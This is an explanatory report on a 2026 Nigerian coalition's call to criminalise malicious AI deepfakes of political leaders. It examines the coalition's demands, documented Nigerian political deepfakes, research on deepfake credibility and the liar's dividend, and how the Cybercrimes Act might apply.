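# The 2026 call to criminalise AI deepfakes of political leaders in Nigeria

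## What did the coalition ask for, and who is behind it?

On 22 April 2026 a Nigerian group, the Coalition for Ethical Technology and Democratic Integrity (CETDI), held a press conference in Abuja, the capital, and asked the federal government to make malicious deepfakes a crime. A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. CETDI, also known as Citizens' Watch Group, also asked the government to treat "AI-generated blackmail", meaning the use of deepfakes to extort, intimidate or discredit someone, as a threat to national security and a form of cyber-terrorism. The group said the matter was urgent because of the coming elections, which include the presidential election on 16 January 2027.

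Abdullahi Haruna Haruspice, the coalition's convener, spoke for it. Legit.ng's *Tinubu govt asked to criminalise fake AI-generated content against political leaders, others* gives the fuller account of what he said. Nwokwu (2026) covered the same event for the newspaper Leadership in *Criminalise Fake AI Content Targeting Leaders, Others, Coalition Urges Government*. The two reports share whole sentences almost word for word, including some outside quotation marks, so both reporters probably worked from one prepared statement, as is common at press conferences. The second report therefore does little to corroborate the first.

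### The five demands

Legit.ng numbers the demands, and they differ a good deal in how much they would change.

The first request is that the government recognise AI-generated blackmail as a national security threat and classify it as cyber-terrorism. That label would have legal consequences, because the Cybercrimes Act, Nigeria's main law on online offences, already uses "cyber-terrorism" to cover using a computer for purposes of terrorism. "AI-generated blackmail" has no definition in Nigerian law, and neither report gives one from the group. Blackmail ordinarily requires a threat and a demand, such as threatening to release a video unless the victim pays. The coalition uses the word more loosely. Haruspice said the fakes aim to extort and intimidate, but also to mislead the public and sway political outcomes, and a forger can do the last two without threatening anybody. For example, someone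 could release a fabricated clip of a candidate the night before the vote and ask for nothing. Most people would call that propaganda, and it is unclear whether the coalition would want the forger charged with cyber-terrorism.

Second, the group wants urgent "legislative and executive measures" to criminalise malicious deepfake content. Legislation matters most because Nigeria's constitution allows a conviction only for an offence defined in a written law, so a president cannot create the crime by announcement. The law's scope would depend largely on the word "malicious", which neither report defines. It could mean an intent to harm the person in the recording or an intent to fool the audience, which would make for very different laws. Neither report mentions an exception for parody.

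The third demand is for spending on detection technology and public awareness campaigns. Haruspice said the fakes are extremely difficult to detect without specialised forensic capabilities. If so, a new offence would be hard to use until investigators had those capabilities, since a prosecutor would normally have to show first that the recording is fake.

The fourth demand is that the government direct public office holders to strengthen their digital security and "verification systems". The reports do not describe these systems, but the term could plausibly mean an official channel where a journalist or voter could check whether a statement came from the office holder. This demand would not require a new criminal offence and is probably the cheapest of the five to meet.

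Fifth, the coalition wants the government to direct law enforcement agencies to investigate and prosecute offenders. This is slightly at odds with the second demand. Offenders can be prosecuted now only if existing law already covers malicious deepfakes, and in that case the argument for a new offence has to rest on some gap in that law. The group doesn't name one in either report. Perhaps it wants the government to use the present law now and pass a better one soon.

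In addition to the five requests to government, Haruspice asked political actors not to use AI tools maliciously and asked Nigerians to check material before sharing it.

The proposal would cover more than politicians, although both headlines make it sound like a special protection for them by putting "leaders" first and grouping everyone else under "others". The second demand covers malicious deepfake content whoever appears in it, and Legit.ng describes the group's concern as extending to private individuals. A teacher whose former partner circulates a fabricated nude image of her would be covered by such a law, as a minister would. That makes the proposal easier to defend than the headlines suggest. But their emphasis matches the coalition's own, since it named only prominent people as being at risk.

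### The people it named

The two reports carry the same eight names.

| Person | Position | Relation to the administration |
|---|---|---|
| Bola Tinubu | President, and candidate of the ruling All Progressives Congress (APC) | Heads it |
| Seyi Tinubu | Neither report gives an office | The president's son |
| Nyesom Wike | Minister of the Federal Capital Territory, the district around Abuja | Cabinet member |
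| Samuel Ogbuku | Managing director of the Niger Delta Development Commission, a federal agency | Federal office holder |
| Bashir Bayo Ojulari | Head of NNPC, the state oil company | Federal appointee |
| Hakeem Muri-Okunola | Neither report gives an office; Tinubu made him his principal private secretary in 2023 | Presidential aide |
| Joash Amupitan | Chairman of the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) | Heads a body that is independent by law |
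| Segun Showunmi | Senior figure in the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP) | None by office |

Six of the eight belong to the administration or stand close to it. Amupitan is a separate case: the president appoints INEC's chairman, with the Senate's approval, but the commission is supposed to act independently of him. That leaves Showunmi as the one person whom the coalition identified by membership of a party other than the president's, and he is not running for president. (Wike was a PDP governor before he joined Tinubu's cabinet, so party labels are a rough guide here.)

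Of the 18 presidential candidates on INEC's final list, which Adeleye (2026) sets out in *Nigeria*, the coalition named only President Tinubu. Leaving out his challengers is a little excusable because the parties' primaries did not open until 23 April, the day after the press conference, so nobody was formally a candidate yet. But Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi, who came second and third in the 2023 presidential election, were already well known, and a fabricated confession would hurt a challenger at least as much as a sitting president.

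The coalition seems to have been worried mainly about fakes aimed at the government's side. Legit.ng's version of the list ends with several other key actors "in the current administration", and the outlet quotes Haruspice placing people "within and around the Presidency" among those at heightened risk. Both reports present the list as partial, so the coalition may have had opposition politicians in mind too.

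### The claim of "credible intelligence"

The coalition called the eight vulnerable, but neither report says that any of them had been threatened or had been the subject of a particular fake.

According to Legit.ng, Haruspice said the coalition had received "credible intelligence" and seen troubling patterns, which suggested that local and foreign actors were using AI-generated material to blackmail, defame and destabilise prominent Nigerians. Nwokwu's account mentions the patterns and the foreign actors but not the intelligence. In both accounts, Haruspice offers no recording or blackmail message, and he does not identify a suspect, name a foreign country, or say where the intelligence came from. There is no sign that the group published any evidence afterwards.

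Nobody outside the coalition can check the claim, so it shouldn't count as evidence that such a campaign existed. It could still be true, since victims of blackmail have a reason to keep quiet and a group might withhold details to protect an informant. But the case for a new law has to be based on fakes that other people have documented.

### What is known about the group

Neither report says when CETDI was founded, how many members it has, who funds it or whether it is a registered body. Neither describes Haruspice beyond his title of convener. Searches for the coalition's full name and for his name found no other coverage of the press conference, and nothing about the coalition's registration, funding, membership or earlier campaigns.

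The group may still have existed before it made this call. Those searches did not cover the register of the Corporate Affairs Commission, where Nigerian companies and associations register, or the group's other name, Citizens' Watch Group, under which it may have a longer history. No member organisation appears in either report, so readers cannot yet verify that the group is a coalition.

No evidence shows that the presidency or the ruling party was behind the event. A group with government backing might well have produced the list of names, but so might private citizens who assumed that the most powerful people make the most attractive targets. The proposal has to be judged on its merits, because its sponsor's identity has almost no bearing on whether it is sound.

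### How people make deepfakes

Definitions of deepfakes vary. Vanguard's *As global data protection agencies double-down on AI-generated imageries* counts images, video or audio as deepfakes whether someone made or edited them with AI tools or with ordinary editing software. This report uses the narrower sense, which requires AI. It excludes a misleadingly cut recording of a real speech or an old photograph with a false caption. Such material can deceive just as well, but a law written only for AI would not cover it.

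To make voice cloning software, developers train a model on many hours of speech from many people, until it can turn text into sound and represent what distinguishes one voice from another. The forger then supplies a short recording of the target, sometimes less than a minute long. The software reduces that voice to a set of numbers covering features such as pitch and timbre, and uses them to generate speech from whatever text the forger types. Politicians' voices are easy to clone because so much clean audio of them is public.

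The classic method of face replacement uses a neural network with an encoder and two decoders. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a compact numerical summary of its expression, angle and lighting. Each decoder is trained to rebuild one particular person's face from such a summary. To make the fake, the forger films an actor, runs every frame through the encoder, and rebuilds the face with the target's decoder. This produces the target's face with the actor's expressions, and software blends it back into the frame. This method needs many pictures of both people. Newer tools can work from a single photograph, and some generate an entire scene from a picture and a written description.

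Forgers often need to fake only the voice. *Nigeria's AI Ambitions Vs. the Regulatory Void* (allAfrica, 2026) describes a Nigerian case from 2025, in which scammers laid AI-generated speech over a genuine early-2024 video of Martins Vincent Otse, a popular social media influencer. The cloned voice promoted an online chatting scheme that would supposedly pay up to $1,000 a month. The motive was fraud, not politics, but the same technique would work with footage of a minister. Such fakes are also hard to expose because the pictures are real, so a viewer who looks for a distorted face will not find one.

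### Who would make and enforce a new law

A new federal offence would need both chambers of the National Assembly, the Senate and the House of Representatives, to pass the same text. The president, who is at the top of the coalition's list, would then ordinarily have to sign the bill. If he refuses, two-thirds of each chamber can pass it without him.

The Electoral Act 2026 is a recent, contested example of the process. According to a Premium Times report in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the House passed a version that required officials to transmit results electronically from polling stations. The Senate rejected that requirement, but after protests and pressure from opposition parties, it allowed electronic transmission as an option, with manual transmission where the internet fails. Tinubu signed the act on 18 February 2026.

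Enforcement would fall mainly to the Nigeria Police Force and the Department of State Services (DSS). The police, under their Inspector-General, investigate crime, including online offences. The DSS is the domestic intelligence agency and also brings its own criminal cases. INEC instead registers voters, publishes the lists of candidates and runs federal and state elections.

A dispute over Amupitan, the electoral commission's chairman, shows how these roles fit together. Social media users had alleged that his phone number was linked to a controversial account on X. INEC's *WHY NIGERIANS SHOULD TRUST THE COMMISSION* (2026) reports that he said at a meeting in London on 12 November that he had never operated an X account, that an independent forensic review existed, and that the matter was now with the security agencies (the DSS and the Inspector-General). The dispute was about online authenticity,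 though it did not involve a deepfake.

### The election

INEC originally set the presidential and National Assembly elections for 20 February 2027, and the governorship and state assembly elections for 6 March. It moved them to 16 January and 6 February after the Electoral Act 2026 changed the legal timelines and Muslim groups objected that the original dates would fall during Ramadan. That left just under nine months between the coalition's press conference and the presidential vote. National campaigns opened on 19 August and state campaigns on 9 September.

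The new dates still stood in early December 2026. In late October, the campaign council of the African Democratic Congress (ADC), an opposition party, had alleged a plot to press INEC into postponing the presidential vote. Agbakwuru, Jannamike and Chapiodekina (2026), in *Nigeria*, quoted the information minister, Mohammed Idris, dismissing the story as fake news. INEC then ruled out any change (Idakwo, 2026, *2027 Elections*) and promised the final voters' register for 15 December. Both dates also appear in INEC's *Full Election Calendar*.

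Tinubu is seeking a second term with Vice-President Kashim Shettima as his running mate. His best-known opponents are Atiku, a former vice-president running for the ADC, and Obi, who is running for the Nigeria Democratic Congress. Seyi Makinde, the governor of Oyo State, is standing for the Allied Peoples Movement, Donald Duke for the Peoples Redemption Party, Adewole Adebayo for the Social Democratic Party and Omoyele Sowore for the African Action Congress.

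Some of them may yet withdraw. On 30 November opposition parties set up a six-member committee to recommend a joint candidate. Atiku, Obi, Makinde, Duke and Adebayo took part in those talks, according to a Premium Times report in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Duke said all of them had signed a commitment to accept the result. Two days later a spokesman for Atiku said Atiku was already the coalition's candidate and would not step down. Alike (2026), in *Nigeria*, found no agreement with 41 days left, and noted that the APC had won in 2023 with less than 40 per cent of the vote against a divided opposition.

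## How much harm have political deepfakes done in Nigeria, and can they sway voters?

Faked recordings and pictures of public figures are common in Nigeria, and some have drawn hundreds of thousands of views, which supports the coalition's general worry. There is almost no public evidence for its more specific claim that people are using such material for blackmail, and nobody has shown that a fake changed the result of a Nigerian election.

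### Fakes in the 2023 campaign

On 24 February 2023, the day before the last presidential election, an audio clip spread in which Atiku Abubakar, then the PDP's candidate, seemed to plot with his running mate and campaign director to rig the vote. *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election* (Shibayan, 2023), published the same day by the news site TheCable, showed that the clip was made of phrases cut from old speeches and joined together. The conversation was incoherent, the background noise kept changing, and the voice that said "rig" belonged to none of the three men. CDD Fact Check's *Audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning with INEC to rig elections* reaches the same conclusion. Both checks used the same detection program, so they are not fully independent, but Shibayan's other evidence doesn't rely on the program.

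Shibayan called the clip a deepfake, using a dictionary definition that covers any convincing alteration. The clip probably wasn't a deepfake in the narrower sense, which requires AI. Ordinary audio software can cut and join speeches, and neither check identified a cloned voice. A law limited to AI would therefore probably not have covered the most notorious fake of the campaign.

Another doctored recording reached more people, but only after the vote. In it, former president Olusegun Obasanjo seemed to reject the result and ask Donald Duke, a former state governor, to rally Nigerians in protest. Part of the audio apparently came from a real phone call. The post carrying the recording had 550,800 views by early March, according to TheCable's *Circulating audio of Obasanjo, Donald Duke was doctored to mislead Nigerians*.

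Some fakes favoured a candidate. *AI-generated disinformation looms ahead of Nigeria’s 2027 elections*, by the Nigerian fact-checking organisation Dubawa, describes videos that showed Elon Musk, Donald Trump and Hollywood actors endorsing Peter Obi. Dubawa attributes most of them to enthusiastic supporters with loose or no ties to his campaign.

### The accounts Dubawa traced

Dubawa also followed individual accounts on X, TikTok and other platforms up to July 2025. The table gives the main political examples, along with a 49-minute YouTube video in which Obi appeared to praise the military ruler of Burkina Faso. *The rise of deepfakes and the fight for digital truth* (Emudianughe, 2025) describes that video in more detail.

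| Posted | What it seemed to show | Recorded reach |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Tinubu promising petrol at 100 naira a litre | 91,200 views |
| August 2024 | Trump begging Nigerians to vote for him | 73,500 likes, 17,700 shares |
| May 2025 | Trump talking at length about Nigeria's oil, politics and army | 421,500 views |
| May 2025 | Obi reading an admiring letter to Ibrahim Traoré of Burkina Faso | 136,000 views |
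| June 2025 | Soldiers guarding cattle in Yelwata, Benue State | No count |
| July 2025 | Obi having tea with Sani Abacha, the late military dictator | 134,000 views |
| July 2025 | Tinubu gasping in a hospital bed | No count |
| No date given | Trump announcing changes to immigration policy towards Nigeria | 871,000 views |

Dubawa exposed the petrol video, which laid a new voice over real footage from 2023, and the Traoré letter. Other fact-checkers exposed the cattle video and the plea for votes attributed to Trump. Tinubu disproved the hospital clip by attending the burial of his predecessor, Muhammadu Buhari.

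The two most-viewed fakes are of Trump, whom the coalition had no reason to list. Even 871,000 views is less than 1 per cent of the 93 million Nigerians registered to vote in 2023, and some viewers will have lived abroad or watched twice. View counts are also a poor guide to how dangerous a video is. The cattle video appeared days after gunmen killed more than 100 people in Yelwata, in a region where farmers and herders have fought for years, and its fake newsreader said the army cared more about cows than about human lives. If any of these clips could have got somebody killed, it was that one, though Dubawa does not link it to a particular attack.

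Obi was the victim of the Abacha picture, which appeared on the day he denied ever having met Abacha. Some people who replied to the post took the picture as proof that he was lying. The account that posted it advertised itself as a "Reputation builder and seller", which suggests that some political deepfakes are posted for money.

The coalition also blamed foreign actors. Dubawa mentions Russian and Iranian influence campaigns in Africa, but does not tie either country to any clip in the table. A fake of an American president doesn't prove foreign involvement, since someone in Lagos may well have made it.

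### The cases of 2026

In January a deepfake showed Florence Ajimobi, the widow of a former governor of Oyo State, making inflammatory remarks about the state's 2027 elections. She publicly disowned it, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections* (2026), an entry in the organisation's public monitor of AI incidents. The monitor also lists the fake recording of Tinubu that spread in May, in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria* (2026). Software writes the monitor's summaries, so they are more useful for finding incidents than as evidence of them.

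The armed forces have disowned at least three videos of General Olufemi Oluyede, the Chief of Defence Staff. In the earliest, a deepfake of him announced that the military would forcibly recruit young people from the age of 18, according to Channels TV's *Military Denies Plan To Forcefully Enlist Young Nigerians*.

Defence Headquarters disowned another video on 9 June 2026, but press reports disagreed about who was in it. News Times (2026) named Oluyede. The Guardian Nigeria's *Defence HQ debunks AI-generated video of Gwabin* names his predecessor, Christopher Gwabin Musa, and calls Oluyede the head of the army. According to Aleke (2026), in *‘Purveyors of Misinformation Misrepresent CDS as COAS’*, the military complained that people were presenting Oluyede as the army chief. The most likely explanation is that somebody used out-of-date titles, since Oluyede had moved up from the army post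 in October 2025. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* classes the video as a hazard rather than an incident because it had so far done no direct or indirect harm.

The third video linked Oluyede to party politics. The military called it a deliberate fabrication made with AI, according to Voice of Nigeria, the state broadcaster. The Guardian Nigeria's *DHQ raises alarm over AI video linking CDS to politics* (2026) dates the statement to 27 August. This video is probably the most serious of the three, because Nigeria has a history of coups and voters have good reason to fear a general who takes sides. In all three cases the military exposed the fake. It is well placed to know what its commander said, but its statements are weaker evidence of how the videos were made.

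Obi was a target again in June. Police in Abuja said someone had altered footage to create a false story about him, according to *FCT Police Debunk Altered Viral Video of Peter Obi, Order Investigation* (2026), a Vanguard report carried by allAfrica. The footage was from 2024, when officers went to his party's headquarters during a leadership dispute. A month later social media users shared a 2024 interview as if it were new. In it, a former vice-chairman of the ruling party seemed to say the party could win in 2027 only by rigging the vote. The deception didn't require AI, because the clip was simply old, as the fact-checking group Africa Check found in *Interview With Former Vice Chair of Nigeria's Ruling APC* (2026), also carried by allAfrica.

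Since campaigning began, a newer kind of fake has inflated the size of crowds. On 15 November Dada Olusegun, a media aide to the president, posted a picture on X of a huge crowd at Tinubu's rally in Plateau State the day before. Other users called it AI-generated and posted their own footage of empty seats. Olusegun could not be reached, according to the Leadership report in allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026). No forensic check settled whether the picture was fake, and empty seats in one part of a stadium don't prove that a picture of another part is fake. But Lois Ugbede, an editor at Dubawa, told the German broadcaster DW that parties were already using inflated crowds to suggest a large following, as reported in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026). A law against malicious deepfakes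 might not cover such pictures, since they don't attribute false statements to anyone.

### Is any of this blackmail?

The cases so far number 18, counting the celebrity endorsements as one and excluding the genuine old interview. All 18 spread a false political message or impression, although AI's role in the Atiku, Obasanjo and police recordings is doubtful or unproven, and the Plateau picture is still in dispute. Three more cases had other aims. Two were frauds, namely the scam that used the influencer Martins Otse and a fabricated video in which Senator Saliu Mustapha appeared to endorse a Ponzi scheme. The third was a fake sex clip of Adams Oshiomhole, a former governor of Edo State, which Dubawa describes as an attempt to ruin his reputation.

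No one reported a demand for money, silence or a favour in any of the 21 cases. The Oshiomhole clip comes closest, since a forger could have threatened to release it before doing so, but no one reported such a threat.

The count of public fakes is weaker evidence against the coalition than it looks, because fact-checkers find what people post in public. A blackmailer sends the fake to the victim and never posts it if the victim pays, so the count would include very little extortion even if extortion were common. The count does show that the harm Nigerians can document is disinformation, which a law designed around blackmail would not fit well.

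Of the eight people the coalition named, only Tinubu is a main target in these cases. The coalition left out Obi, who appears repeatedly, and Atiku, who appears once, in the vote-rigging audio.

### Women as targets

In a February 2026 report on the use of AI to abuse women, the Nigerian advocacy firm Gatefield forecast that by 2030 AI-enabled abuse could reach up to 70 million Nigerian women and girls a year, and that abusers could directly target 30 to 35 million of them. *70 Million Nigerian Women, Girls May Face AI-Facilitated Online Abuse By 2030* (Premium Times, on allAfrica, 2026) explains the method.

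Gatefield started from a projection that Nigeria will have nearly 200 million internet users by 2030, almost half of them women. It assumed that 50 to 60 per cent of those women would come across harmful content each year and that 25 to 30 per cent would be direct targets. For just under 100 million women, those published rates give at most 60 million exposed and 30 million targeted. Gatefield's headline figures are higher, so it may have used another scenario for them.

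The rates are rough estimates based on public data, modelling and Gatefield's own 2025 data, in which nearly half of Nigerian internet users had experienced online harm and 58 per cent of the victims were women. Those figures cover online harm of every kind, most of which presumably involves no AI. Exposure is also a very broad category, which would seem to include a woman who scrolls past an abusive fake of somebody else.

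The individual cases are better evidence than the forecast. Someone used Grok, the chatbot on X, to make a fake nude image of the singer Ayra Starr. It spread across several platforms before X suspended the account, and the authorities opened no criminal investigation. Similar fakes of the actor Kehinde Bankole appeared in 2025. Forgers also made deepfake audio and a fabricated video of Senator Natasha Akpoti-Uduaghan while she was publicly accusing the Senate president, Godswill Akpabio, of sexual harassment. Gatefield infers from the timing that somebody used AI to make her less believable. This is plausible, but the timing alone can't identify who did it.

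Emudianughe adds that Nigerians without technical training can now do this, citing a 21 Magazine investigation into users who put women's faces on pornographic images with free software. Gatefield cites research on Nigerian women whose intimate images were shared without their consent, in which nearly 90 per cent reported depression and suicidal thoughts. Those images were not necessarily fakes, but a convincing fake could plausibly do similar damage. If AI blackmail is happening in Nigeria, the victims are more likely to be private women threatened with intimate images than cabinet ministers.

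### Can a deepfake change a vote?

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger tested invented scandals about a well-known senator on 5,750 Americans, presenting them as deepfake video, audio or text. Up to half of the participants believed the video, but the same false story was just as believable as a recording or a headline. Most people who worry about deepfakes assume instead that video deceives better than words.

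A deepfake can deceive voters without changing their views. Dobber and colleagues tested its effect on attitudes with 278 participants in the Netherlands in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2021). People who saw a deepfake of a Dutch politician making an offensive joke rated him lower than a control group did. Their opinion of his party did not change, except in a small subgroup whom the joke was designed to offend. The researchers measured opinions right after the video, so the result is only weak evidence of how a deepfake would affect votes on polling day.

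These experiments suggest that a deepfake can hurt a politician, but probably no more than a well-made lie in another form. Deepfake tools have improved a great deal since then, and none of the participants was Nigerian, so the results may differ in Nigeria today. On this evidence, the argument for treating AI as a special threat has to rest on cost and volume. In *AI and the Rise of Synthetic Media* (2026), Akintunde Babatunde, who runs the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development in Abuja, argues that Nigeria has had propaganda for decades, and that AI changes how cheaply people can make convincing material and how far it travels. INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, gave a similar warning in August, according to allAfrica's *AI-Generated Fake Results, Deepfakes Could Fuel 2027 Election Misinformation* (2026).

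Evidence from a real campaign is more reassuring. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that synthetic images appeared on social media but did not substantially shape what people paid attention to. Most of the accounts that posted many deepfakes had small followings. Highly realistic fakes were rare but drew more engagement than most other political deepfakes, so one of them could do serious damage even if most deepfakes have little effect.

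Shibayan judged from Twitter view counts that thousands of people had heard the Atiku recording. Atiku lost to Tinubu by about 1.8 million votes. Even if the recording had turned all of those listeners against him, it would not have changed the winner, and many of them presumably supported his rivals already. To change the result, the clip would have needed an unseen audience hundreds of times larger than the one visible on Twitter.

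Deepfakes might also discourage people from voting. DW's *Nigeria 2023 election* reports that Tonye Bakare, a fact-checker for the news agency AFP, said during the 2023 campaign that disinformation about candidates and INEC was having this effect. Bakare was giving an informed impression, not a measurement, and neither of the two experiments tested turnout.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also help a politician caught out by a genuine recording. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, he can dismiss the recording as one of them. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

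In *The Liar’s Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) measured this effect in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about, or watched on video, a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then saw a supposed reply in which the politician either said that nobody could tell what was true any more or blamed his opponents for a smear. Others saw an apology, a plain denial or no reply, depending on the experiment.

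When a scandal was reported in text, politicians won more support by calling it fake than by staying silent or apologising, whether they appealed to uncertainty or blamed opponents. Both approaches did at least as well as a simple denial. They mostly failed against video. Appealing to uncertainty gained nothing, and blaming opponents helped in only one of the two studies that used video. A fact-check could also wipe out the gain. If the video finding still held, it would be good news for Nigeria, where the damaging material is often video.

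Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the American participants had resisted the lie because many already knew the clips. They ran their own experiment in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, mostly students. They used genuine footage of two little-known American state politicians who slurred their words and were allegedly drunk. Half the participants read a statement that the video was a deepfake, and the others read an apology.

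On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after falsely claiming the video was a deepfake, but only 2.97 and 3.01 after apologising. The type of reply accounted for roughly 22 per cent of the variation in the ratings, a large effect by the standards of such research. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

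Grohmann and colleagues found that lying worked better than apologising, but they had no group that saw the video without any reply, so they could not test whether lying also works better than silence when there is video. Part of the gap between lying and apologising may reflect the damage done by admitting to being drunk at work. Their results suggest this, since only about a sixth of the advantage came from people believing the video was fake.

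Babatunde told DW about a Nigerian lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a recent campaign rally and then claimed that clips of the remarks were manipulated. Babatunde did not name the lawmaker, so outsiders can't compare the denial with the footage.

A clearer public example came on 28 November, when Ibrahim Kabir Masari, President Tinubu's adviser on political matters, said in an interview that AI had produced videos then spreading of crowds at Tinubu's events. The crowds were chanting "Ba ma yi, ba ma so", Hausa for "We don't want it". NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026) records his argument that people can now fabricate such images, but includes no evidence that anybody fabricated these. He may be right. But two weeks earlier, critics had accused another of the president's aides of inventing a friendly crowd, and both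 sides can use the same general doubt about AI to support their accusations.

The opposition has used the defence too. In April 2023 the news site Peoples Gazette published a phone call in which Obi seemed to ask a prominent bishop, David Oyedepo, for Christian votes and to describe the election as a "religious war". Many of his supporters said AI had generated it. One of his spokesmen called the audio manipulated, while another complained that opponents were taking it out of context, which more or less concedes that it was real. News Central's *Nigeria’s Labour Party in Disarray Over Alleged Leaked Phone Conversation* gives both statements.

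PRNigeria (2023) found no sign of deepfake technology in the call and matched details in it to known events. For example, Obi said he was in Onitsha, and his posts from that week place him there. The detection program that had flagged the Atiku clip also found no alteration in this one, but ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* cautions that the program's effectiveness was in question. Obi threatened to sue, but Peoples Gazette (2025), itself a party to the dispute, reported that one of his allies said in 2025 that he had never intended to. The evidence suggests that the call was genuine but doesn't prove it.

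If the recording was genuine, Obi's defenders misled voters without making a deepfake. None of the coalition's five demands would address that kind of deception. A new offence might make it worse, because a politician could then respond to a genuine recording by accusing whoever published it of a crime.

### What nobody can count

The view counts above all come from public platforms, but much of Nigerian politics happens on WhatsApp. Dubawa puts the share of online Nigerians who use it at 95 per cent, and *Nigeria's First 'Deepfake Election'* (2026), about a report by the communications consultancy Bloomwit Africa, puts it at 96.5 per cent. WhatsApp encrypts each message on the sender's phone and only the recipients' phones can decrypt it, so neither a fact-checker nor the company can look up how many private groups have received a particular clip.

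A large amount of sharing probably happens out of public view. During the 2023 election, people shared doctored photos and videos on WhatsApp on a massive scale, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. Dubawa describes a woman from Yelwata who came across the cattle video on Facebook. By the time she sent it to someone who could check it, it had already spread through WhatsApp and Telegram. A correction won't necessarily reach the same people, and they may find a clip from a relative more convincing than one from a stranger on X.

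Researchers can see some of what circulates in messaging groups if users agree to share their messages. Garimella and Chauchard did this with several hundred people in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, and reported in *How prevalent is AI misinformation?* (2024) that only about 1 per cent of the most widely forwarded messages contained AI-generated material. They collected the messages in 2023, when convincing video was far harder to make, and the people with the most to hide are unlikely to have volunteered their chats.

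## What does Nigerian law already punish?

Threatening to release a fabricated recording unless the victim pays is already a crime in Nigeria, whether or not the blackmailer used AI. The law is much less clear about someone who publishes a deepfake and demands nothing, which is what seems to have happened in all the documented Nigerian cases. No statute specifically covers deepfakes, so a prosecutor would have to choose from the Cybercrimes Act, two older criminal codes and the Electoral Act 2026. The victim could also complain under the Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023.

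An invented case helps show how these laws differ. Suppose the governor of a southern state is running for re-election on 6 February 2027. In early January, a man clones the governor's voice to make a clip in which the governor seems to admit taking a bribe from a road contractor. He sends it to the governor on WhatsApp and demands 20 million naira to keep it private. The governor refuses, so the man posts the clip on Facebook. A woman who believes it is real forwards it to her family. A comedian then clones the same voice for a clip in which the governor boasts that he accepts bribes only in yams, and labels it "AI parody".

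### Forgery and impersonation

Section 13 of the Cybercrimes Act, on computer-related forgery, comes closest to a general ban on deepfakes. The Council of Europe's *Nigeria Cybercrime legislation* reprints the text. It covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer or network and inputs, alters, deletes or suppresses data, producing inauthentic data that they intend people to treat as genuine. The penalty is at least three years in prison, a fine of at least 7 million naira, or both.

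The prosecution doesn't have to prove a threat, a loss or harm to reputation. The forger in the example used a computer to produce words the governor never spoke and wanted people to believe them, so he is guilty on the plain wording. The woman made nothing and thought the clip was real. The comedian made inauthentic data, but his label is good evidence that he didn't want to fool anybody.

Section 13 is broader than the international model. The Council of Europe prints it beside Article 7 of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime. Article 7 covers false data only if the offender wants others to act on it "for legal purposes", as with a forged contract or payment record. It also requires the offender to act "without right", and it lets countries require dishonest intent. Section 13 has none of these limits. A defence lawyer would presumably argue that forgery is about false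 documents and that a court should read the section that narrowly. If the court agreed, most political deepfakes would fall outside it.

Section 22 covers identity theft and impersonation. Two parts of it, as enacted in 2015, fit deepfakes better than the Act's definition of identity theft, which means stealing personal information to obtain goods and services electronically. One punishes the dishonest use of another person's electronic signature, password or other "unique identification feature", which could plausibly include a voice. The other punishes anyone who fraudulently impersonates a person to gain an advantage, obtain property or put that person at a disadvantage. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine of 7 million naira, or both.

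The forger probably commits impersonation, since he wanted the governor's money and then wanted to hurt him. But a court might decide that posting a fake confession is a different kind of wrong. An impersonator usually deals with one person while pretending to be another, as when a fraudster rings a bank in a customer's name, and the forger never posed as the governor in his dealings with him.

Section 14 applies to anyone who, intending to defraud, sends an electronic message that misrepresents facts and causes a loss to someone who relies on it. The minimum penalties are five years in prison and a fine of 10 million naira, though the garbled wording seems to let a court impose just one of them. The section would fit the scam that used the influencer Martins Otse's cloned voice, but not the invented case, because the governor paid nothing.

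### Section 24: false messages

Section 24 of the Act is titled "cyberstalking", which is misleading. The Act defines cyberstalking as a course of conduct that would make a reasonable person afraid, but sending a single message can violate section 24. Subsection (1) covers pornographic and false messages, and subsection (2) covers threats and extortion.

Subsection (1) used to be much wider. The 2015 version covered grossly offensive and menacing messages, as well as false ones that the sender meant to cause annoyance, insult or "needless anxiety". President Tinubu signed an amendment on 28 February 2024. The stated purpose of the Federal Republic of Nigeria's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024) is to insert words "inadvertently omitted" from the original, but it also made section 24(1) much narrower.

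The European Union Agency for Asylum's *Journalists and media workers* gives the new wording. Sending a message now breaks subsection (1) if the message is pornographic, or if the sender knows it is false and sends it for one of three purposes: causing a "breakdown of law and order", endangering life or, in the amendment's odd phrase, "causing such message to be sent". The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine of 7 million naira, or both. That fine was worth about $4,200 in October 2024, according to CPJ's *Nigeria police charge 4 journalists with cybercrimes for corruption reporting* (2024).

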